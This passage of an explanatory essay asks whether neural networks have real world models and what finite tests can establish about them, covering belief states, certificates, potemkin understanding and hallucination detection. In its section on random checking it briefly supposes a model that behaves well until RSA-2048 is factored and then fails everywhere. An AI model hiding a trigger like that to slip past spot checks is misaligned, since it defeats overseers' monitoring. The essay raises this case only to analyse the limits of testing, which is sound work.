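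For any source with hidden states of this kind, known as a hidden Markov model, the observer can update a list of probabilities η after each token x by the rule

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a source in one given state produces x and moves to another. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the new probabilities, so dividing by the result makes them sum to one. Researchers call η the belief state.

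Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict the next token from such sources, then fitted weighted sums of the activations to match the belief states. One source had three hidden states, and its possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The weighted sums closely reproduced this fractal. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs and refitted the weighted sums, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the fitting had not created the fractal.

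A second source produced two random bits and then a third that depended on both. Several of its belief states give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later ones, as positions 2 and 3 do for the walker. The network represented these states differently. Distances between the belief states encoded in the network matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions.

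However, this worked only when the probe read all the layers together. Near the output, a network can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token. This may partly explain why, on the inductive bias probe, networks tended to group Othello boards by their next legal moves.

These experiments didn't include interventions, so they don't show that the networks used the belief states. They also can't identify the mechanism that produced the data because, as Shai and colleagues explain, infinitely many hidden Markov models produce the same sequences with the same probabilities. Shai and colleagues expect a network to encode beliefs about the states of the smallest of these models, whatever the internal structure of the real source.

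In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) found belief states in ordinary language models that they had not trained on the data sources. They gave six open models prompts of 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov sources. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, weighted sums of the activations recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and source. Targeted edits to this part of the activations left the predictions about as good as before, but substituting an unrelated belief state made them much worse.

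The models didn't use everything they encoded. For most combinations of model and source, Balcells and colleagues could get better predictions from the model's activations than the model itself produced. Qwen3.5-9B's own predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. As with coin tosses in a prompt, these results show how well a model learns from new data, not how much structure it found in its training text.

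### The same outputs from different internals

Any system that receives inputs of limited length could in principle be replaced by a lookup table. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) uses a construction of this kind to show that two systems can work differently even if no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them. A transformer built by hand also perfectly predicts the source with two random bits, but weighted sums don't recover the belief states from its activations. Low loss therefore doesn't force a network to use the encoding that Shai and colleagues found.

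*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that have the same outputs. Each network receives the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so a single picture shows all of its outputs. One network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which networks evolved without a fixed goal. The researchers trained a second network by gradient descent, the usual method, to draw the same skull.

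Each neuron also has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could display it as a picture. The evolved network had fairly separate parts for separate features. In the trained network, the information about a feature was scattered over many neurons and mixed with information about other features. When the researchers varied individual weights, evolved networks were much better at changing one meaningful feature of a picture at a time.

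Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem. If a model had one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics, learning a better method for the first would not improve the second. This is a hypothesis, since the experiments used tiny networks that each drew one picture. But the experiments show that two networks can give the same output for every input even though one is a better starting point for further learning.

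Such differences are more limited when networks must do more tasks. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), two networks that do the same task may discard different information that the task doesn't require. If both must be able to reconstruct the whole input, neither can discard any information. They could still organise it differently, as the two encodings of hats and glasses did.

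### Should understanding depend on what is inside?

A behaviourist about understanding would say that a model's internal representations shouldn't matter. Teachers decide whether a pupil understands long division by asking her more questions, without examining her brain. If two systems would give the same answers to every possible question, including what-if questions and questions about new subjects, it is hard to see why their inner workings should matter. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) defends a related view, that cognition requires nothing that is invisible in behaviour. But the paper also requires a system's internal representations to have the right structure, partly to exclude lookup tables.

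Better tests of behaviour can also expose differences that earlier tests missed, without anyone looking inside the model. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) discusses Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices that people made in psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices in new experiments better than models designed for those experiments. But it often still predicts them well when researchers remove the instructions or make them misleading, so it probably doesn't use the instructions as people do.

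A representationalist replies that right answers aren't enough, because it matters how they are produced. The standard example is Blockhead, an imaginary machine that Beckmann and Queloz attribute to the philosopher Ned Block. It seems intelligent only because it contains an enormous table of inputs and outputs. The entries are unconnected, so Blockhead never works anything out. Freeborn would deny that it understands anything, since it has only memorised.

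The behaviourist can answer that no such machine could exist. Even the walker on five positions has more than 10⁴³ possible histories of up to 99 moves, far too many to store. A network that predicts correctly after all of them must use some regularity. This is a good reason to treat very broad competence as evidence of an internal model. But it doesn't show that the model is unified. The Othello network, for example, performs well using hundreds of local rules.

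Representationalists also have a more practical argument. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that people who argue about world models often want to know whether good performance will continue outside the test distribution. We have reason to expect sensible moves on unfamiliar boards from a network that computes legal moves from an encoded board, but not from one that looks up common openings. A behaviourist can accept this argument, because it treats the network's internals as evidence about future behaviour rather than as part of what understanding is.

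A minimax definition of success is behaviourist in that it scores only outputs. The learner that memorised which symptoms require surgery met a demanding worst-case standard using only a table. It is therefore reasonable to require that a model's answers depend on a shared representation of the source. Requiring that representation to be organised in a particular way would go too far. Richardson and colleagues consider it unnecessary for a transformer to use the same algorithm as a brain, and the Othello network's encoding of discs seemed odd until someone looked at the board from the current player's side.

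Interventions can test the weaker requirement. Suppose a network outputs the walker's position, its legal moves and the number of steps left to position 5. If changing one encoded position changes all three answers consistently, the network is deriving them from the same representation. If only one answer changes, the network has learned the three tasks at least partly separately, even if it gets all of them right.

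## How much can a finite test establish?

Tests of a model's outputs and interventions on its activations both cover only finitely many cases. What a tester can infer about the rest depends on how she chose the cases she tested and on what else the model might have learned.

### Random tests

Suppose a model correctly answers 3,000 questions drawn i.i.d. from the distribution it will face in use. A model with error rate p would get them all right with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is just under 5 percent when p is 0.1 percent and lower when p is higher. The tester can therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is at most about 0.1 percent. The 95 percent means that a worse model would pass this test at most 5 percent of the time. It isn't the probability that this model is good enough, which also depends on how common bad models are.

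Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) stress in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that this reasoning requires no assumption about how the model works. But it doesn't establish whether the model handles any particular rare input correctly. A question that comes up once in a million draws has a 0.3 percent chance of being among the 3,000. A model that had learned the wrong comparison rule for 25-bit numbers would pass the whole test 99.99 percent of the time.

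The guarantee also requires the test questions and later questions to come from the same distribution. In practice they never quite do, if only because time has passed. One contributor to an online debate proposed checking a random selection of a model's answers during use, which would give a guarantee about average performance even if the training data came from a different distribution. Another replied that this is ordinary i.i.d. testing, since picking answers at random makes them a fair sample of all the answers. The two largely agreed that the test has to match how the model is used, and that training on similar data only makes a good result more likely. They were less sure whether a tester who doesn't know the right answer could rely on a justification that convinces her, since people can be convinced of false things.

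Random checking restores the guarantee for as long as the checking continues, provided the model can't predict which answers will be checked. It doesn't protect against sudden changes. The debate's example was a model that behaves well until someone factors RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. No tester can put the factors into a question before anyone knows them. If a tester checks one answer in a hundred and the model starts getting everything wrong, it will give an average of about a hundred wrong answers before she notices. This may be acceptable for film recommendations, but not if a single wrong answer could be disastrous.

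### Many environments

People often want a model to work in several environments, such as different hospitals. Wu and colleagues ask how many tests it takes to estimate a model's error rate in each of m environments so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within ε of the true rate. If the environments have nothing in common, the number of tests must grow at least in proportion to m/ε². Estimating only the highest error rate is no easier, because the tester doesn't know which environment is the worst.

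Overlap between environments makes the task much easier. The tester can draw all the questions from one shared distribution q and give each result a different weight for each environment. If a kind of question is twice as common in one hospital as in the shared test, its results count double for that hospital. The number of tests required is then at most proportional to

(1 + V) · log(m/δ) / ε², where V = min_q max_i E_q[(p_i/q − 1)²]

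Here p_i is the distribution of questions in environment i. V is zero if all the environments are the same, and it grows as their distributions get further from the best shared distribution.

For example, suppose each of 1,000 hospitals treats half of the conditions on a shared list, and sees each of those conditions equally often. If the shared test covers the whole list evenly, each p_i/q is either 0 or 2, so V is at most 1. Ignoring constants, estimating every hospital's error rate to within one percentage point, with δ = 0.05, takes about 200,000 tests with the shared method and about 100 million if the tester examines each hospital separately. A finite test can sometimes cover infinitely many environments, such as sequences of 100 coin tosses for every possible probability of heads.

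The tester has to know how common each question is in each environment, and the guarantee still covers only average errors. A worst case over inputs is the extreme version of this problem, in which every input is its own environment. These environments don't overlap, so without further knowledge about the model, the tester has to try every input.

### Certificates

A tester who knows which rules the model might have learned may not need to test every input. A certificate for a rule is a set of examples, labelled by that rule, that rules out every candidate that disagrees with it on any input. If the only candidates are "at least as large" and "strictly larger", a single pair of equal numbers is a certificate. If every way of labelling pairs of ten-bit numbers is a candidate, the smallest certificate contains all 1,048,576 pairs.

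Every finite class contains a rule with a small certificate. We can find one by choosing an input on which the rules disagree, keeping the smaller group, and repeating until one rule is left. Each step removes at least half of the remaining rules, so a class of a million rules contains one with a certificate of at most 20 examples.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, show that a slightly larger class can destroy this advantage. Their main result concerns circuits of threshold gates, each of which is a linear classifier. Suppose a circuit with at least two layers computes the right rule on n input bits, and the class of rivals includes circuits with one more gate. The proof constructs a rival for every possible input:

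1. Set the extra gate to output 1 on that input and 0 on all others.
2. Connect it to the output gate with a weight large enough to override everything else, so that the circuit gives the wrong answer on that input.
3. The rival agrees with the right rule everywhere else, so only a test on that one input can rule it out.
4. There are 2ⁿ rivals, and no two of them fail on the same input. Each labelled example therefore rules out at most one of them, and a certificate needs 2ⁿ examples.

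The same argument works whenever the rivals' mistakes don't overlap. For 50-bit inputs, it shows that a certificate needs every possible input, about a quadrillion examples. But some of the same rules have small certificates if the class doesn't include the extra gate. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove a similar result for a simplified transformer. The larger version has one more attention head (a component that collects information from other positions in the input) in its last layer and keeps six more numbers for each position.

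Tolerating a few mistakes doesn't help much. If the tester accepts any rule that is wrong on at most 1,000 of the 50-bit inputs, she still needs at least 550 billion examples. If she accepts an error rate of 0.1 percent, she needs only a manageable number, but the rule may then be wrong on about a trillion inputs.

### Networks that learned to check sums

These theorems concern what a network could compute, but training might rarely produce such rivals. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis therefore trained transformers to decide whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct. During training, the networks also received the correct sums and carries. The networks then had to pass two checks without a mistake. Each check used up to 20,000 pairs of numbers and tested every pair with its correct sum and with every version of that sum that had one wrong bit. The final test did the same with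 a quarter of all possible pairs, which the researchers had kept out of training.

| Bits in each number | Examples in the final test | Networks that made mistakes | Median mistakes among those networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 164,000 | 1 of 150 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 10 of 150 | 5 |
| 12 | 59 million | 44 of 150 | 15.5 |

No two of the ten faulty ten-bit networks made the same mistake. Ten well-chosen examples would expose all ten networks, but a tester who didn't know where the mistakes were would need 3,010,601 random examples, about 96 percent of the final test, for a 95 percent chance of exposing them all.

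Some knowledge of likely mistakes can help find failures with a smaller test. For ten-bit numbers, the correct sums and those with an error in one of the three highest bits make up a third of the test but include 90 percent of the inputs on which at least one network failed. But for twelve-bit numbers, one faulty network made no mistakes on inputs of this kind.

Most of the networks made no mistakes in the final test, and the rest were right almost every time. Their scattered errors look more like isolated flaws than a different rule for addition. The experiment therefore shows how hard it is to certify a network, but it is weak evidence that the faulty networks failed to learn addition in any useful sense.

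### Why short exams work for people

Certification is easy if the possible mistakes are large or follow a pattern. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which output 1 if an odd number of certain input bits are 1. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if we know that a model computes some parity function, the chance that it computes the wrong one and still passes ten random tests is less than one in a thousand.

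*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa et al., 2025) argues that exams work for people for a similar reason. It defines an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks each relevant string, such as a poem or a definition, as valid or invalid. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if she has the right interpretation, so it is a certificate against the ways people misunderstand the concept. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write haiku that are all wrong in the same way, so one question is enough to reveal the mistake.

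A language model might misunderstand haiku in ways that no person does, in which case passing the same exam wouldn't show that it understands them. Mancoridis and colleagues call it "potemkin understanding" when a model answers a keystone correctly but has the wrong interpretation. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

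"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. After a correct definition, they were wrong about 28 percent of the time when classifying examples, and 40 percent of the time when producing or editing one. A correct definition together with correct answers to classification questions predicted later success only modestly better than a correct definition alone.

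Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rate for classification so that guessing scores 100 percent, which gives their published rate of 55 percent. The online essay *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* criticises this for making the numbers look bigger. It halves the rates for producing and editing examples too, apparently by mistake, since Mancoridis and colleagues describe doubling only the classification rate. The essay's better objection is that the study has no human comparison group, although students also memorise definitions they can't apply. Without that comparison, we don't know whether a correct definition is a keystone even for people.

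Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to classify it as one or the other. The two answers conflicted 11 percent of the time on average, from about 2 percent for o3-mini to 32 percent for GPT-4o. A model with a stable but wrong interpretation of a concept would classify its own examples consistently, so at least some of the failures have a different cause.

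In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) repeated this kind of test with ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they judged their own valid examples and 0.67 when they judged their own invalid ones. In a harder test, a model had to change a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 with a standard error of 0.16, so it may have done no better than chance. All ten models are older than the leading models of late 2026.

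A model can also be consistent and wrong. Someone who thinks "at least as large" means "strictly larger" will answer consistently, but she will be wrong whenever the two sizes are equal. In a medical setting, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models were more likely to repeat mistakes that doctors had confirmed.

### Detecting invalid output

A tester could also look for anything invalid in what a model produces, instead of setting questions. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies this approach using the language game of Gold, Kleinberg and Mullainathan. A detector receives valid strings one at a time and can check whether the model can output any given string. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always correctly reports whether the model can output any invalid string.

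In the earlier list of candidates, L₁ contains every whole number, including the negative ones, and each of the other languages has a lowest number. Suppose a model can output every whole number. All its possible outputs are valid if L₁ is the true language, but some are invalid otherwise. An opponent can defeat any detector with the strategy from Gold's proof. It reveals numbers from 0 up until the detector reports invalid output, which the detector must eventually do because 0 might be the lowest valid number. The opponent then reveals numbers from −1 up until the detector reports invalid output again, then from −2 up, and so on. Every whole number eventually appears, so L₁ is the true language and the model has no invalid outputs, yet the detector keeps raising false alarms forever.

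Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for exactly those collections of languages that a learner can identify. A learner with a working detector could run it on each candidate language as if that candidate were a model's output. The samples would eventually rule out any candidate that lacks a valid string, and the detector would rule out any that contains an invalid one. The first candidate to pass both tests would eventually be the true language. Conversely, a learner that has identified the language can check the model's output against it string by string.

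Some collections do allow detection. If the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, the lowest number in the samples eventually identifies the language. (Karbasi and colleagues give this collection as an example where detection is impossible, but their own theorem implies the opposite.)

Labelled examples of invalid strings make detection possible for every collection. The detector waits until it sees a string labelled invalid that the model can output. If such a string exists, it will eventually appear. But the theorem sets no limit on how long this takes, so seeing none after any fixed number of labels doesn't prove that the model outputs only valid strings. The theorem also assumes that someone can label the strings, which requires knowing the rule or having some other way to check.

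### Passing every efficient test

A tester might instead compare a model's outputs with real examples and look for any statistical difference. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which people have used mainly to make pictures, learn in this way. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into outputs. Another, the discriminator, scores examples and tries to make the average scores of real and generated ones as different as possible. The generator's goal is to minimise

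sup_f |E_real[f] − E_generated[f]|

where the supremum is over the available discriminators f. This is a minimax problem in which the opponent chooses a test rather than a structure.

*Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that a generator can fool every discriminator of reasonable size almost perfectly without having learned the distribution. For many target distributions, there are simple generators that do this. Yet their output distribution is far from the target when the discriminator can be any function whose output changes no faster than its input, however hard it is to compute. The proof assumes that there are local pseudorandom generators, in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed.

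For example, suppose the real examples are random 10,000-bit strings, and a pseudorandom generator stretches 100-bit seeds to the same length. Almost every real string differs from all of the generator's possible outputs in more than 4,000 places, but no efficient test would reveal this.

The theorem shows that such generators exist, but it doesn't show that training tends to find them. Chen and colleagues built one from a function that cryptographers believe to be secure, and the discriminators they trained could not tell its output from random noise. An efficient discriminator would fail even if its average score on each distribution were known exactly, so the limit comes from computation rather than a shortage of samples.

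### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false.

The same result can be a severe test of one claim and a weak test of another. Getting 3,000 random questions right severely tests the claim that a model's error rate is at most 0.1 percent, because a worse model would have had at least a 95 percent chance of getting at least one wrong. It hardly tests the claim that the model has learned the exact rule, because a model that is wrong only on very rare inputs would almost certainly have passed. Similarly, writing a correct definition may be a severe test of a student's understanding but not of a language model's.

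Severity also depends on how the tester got the result. Suppose a company gives 100 models 3,000 questions each and reports only a model that gets them all right. If every model has an error rate of 0.1 percent, the chance that at least one passes is over 99 percent, so the company would probably have a perfect score to report even though every model makes errors.

If every rival rule counts, no finite test of a rule is severe, because some rival will always pass it, as the circuits with one extra gate show. But we don't apply this standard to people. Nobody suspects a pupil of having learned to add correctly except when the first number is 517, because people don't learn that way. To rule out such rivals for a network, we would need evidence about which mistakes its training tends to produce. The experiment with binary sums provides some, and it shows that rare, scattered mistakes can arise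 without anyone putting them there.

### Queries, inspection and proof

A tester can often do better by choosing questions based on earlier answers. If a model fails on one equal pair, for instance, she can try others. But this doesn't help if the earlier answers give no clue to where the mistakes are. Suppose a circuit takes 50-bit numbers and fails only on a run of 2,001 consecutive numbers, which could be anywhere. By the reasoning in Wu and colleagues' proof, even 140 billion well-chosen questions will miss the run about three quarters of the time. A verifier that returned a counterexample whenever the model was wrong would solve the problem, but it would have to do the same search unless it could use more than the model's answers.

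Looking inside the model provides more information than its outputs alone, and can make a test more severe even if it explains only part of the network. Anyone who sees only the outputs of the circuits with an extra gate will miss that gate, but the wiring diagrams show that it overrides all the others on a single input. Trained networks are much harder to read, but even an imperfect local rule like those in the Othello network suggests which boards to test, which is more useful than drawing boards at random.

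Knowing the mechanism can sometimes turn a finite test into a proof. Suppose we know that a circuit adds binary numbers by repeating the same step at each position. The step takes one bit from each number and a carry, and returns a bit of the sum and a new carry. If the step is correct on all eight possible inputs, the circuit adds numbers of any length correctly. Without knowing the mechanism, we would need 2¹⁰⁰ tests to check every pair of 50-bit numbers. The proof is short because the circuit uses the same rule at every position. A network that had learned hundreds of local rules would need a much longer proof, even if it never made a mistake.

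Proving a model correct also requires an exact statement of what it should do, which exists for addition but not for writing good English. Where such a statement exists, checking each answer may be easier than proving the model correct. If a program outputs a proof with every theorem, a proof checker can reject its mistakes. People can then rely on the theorems that pass without knowing whether the program understands them or would get the next one right.
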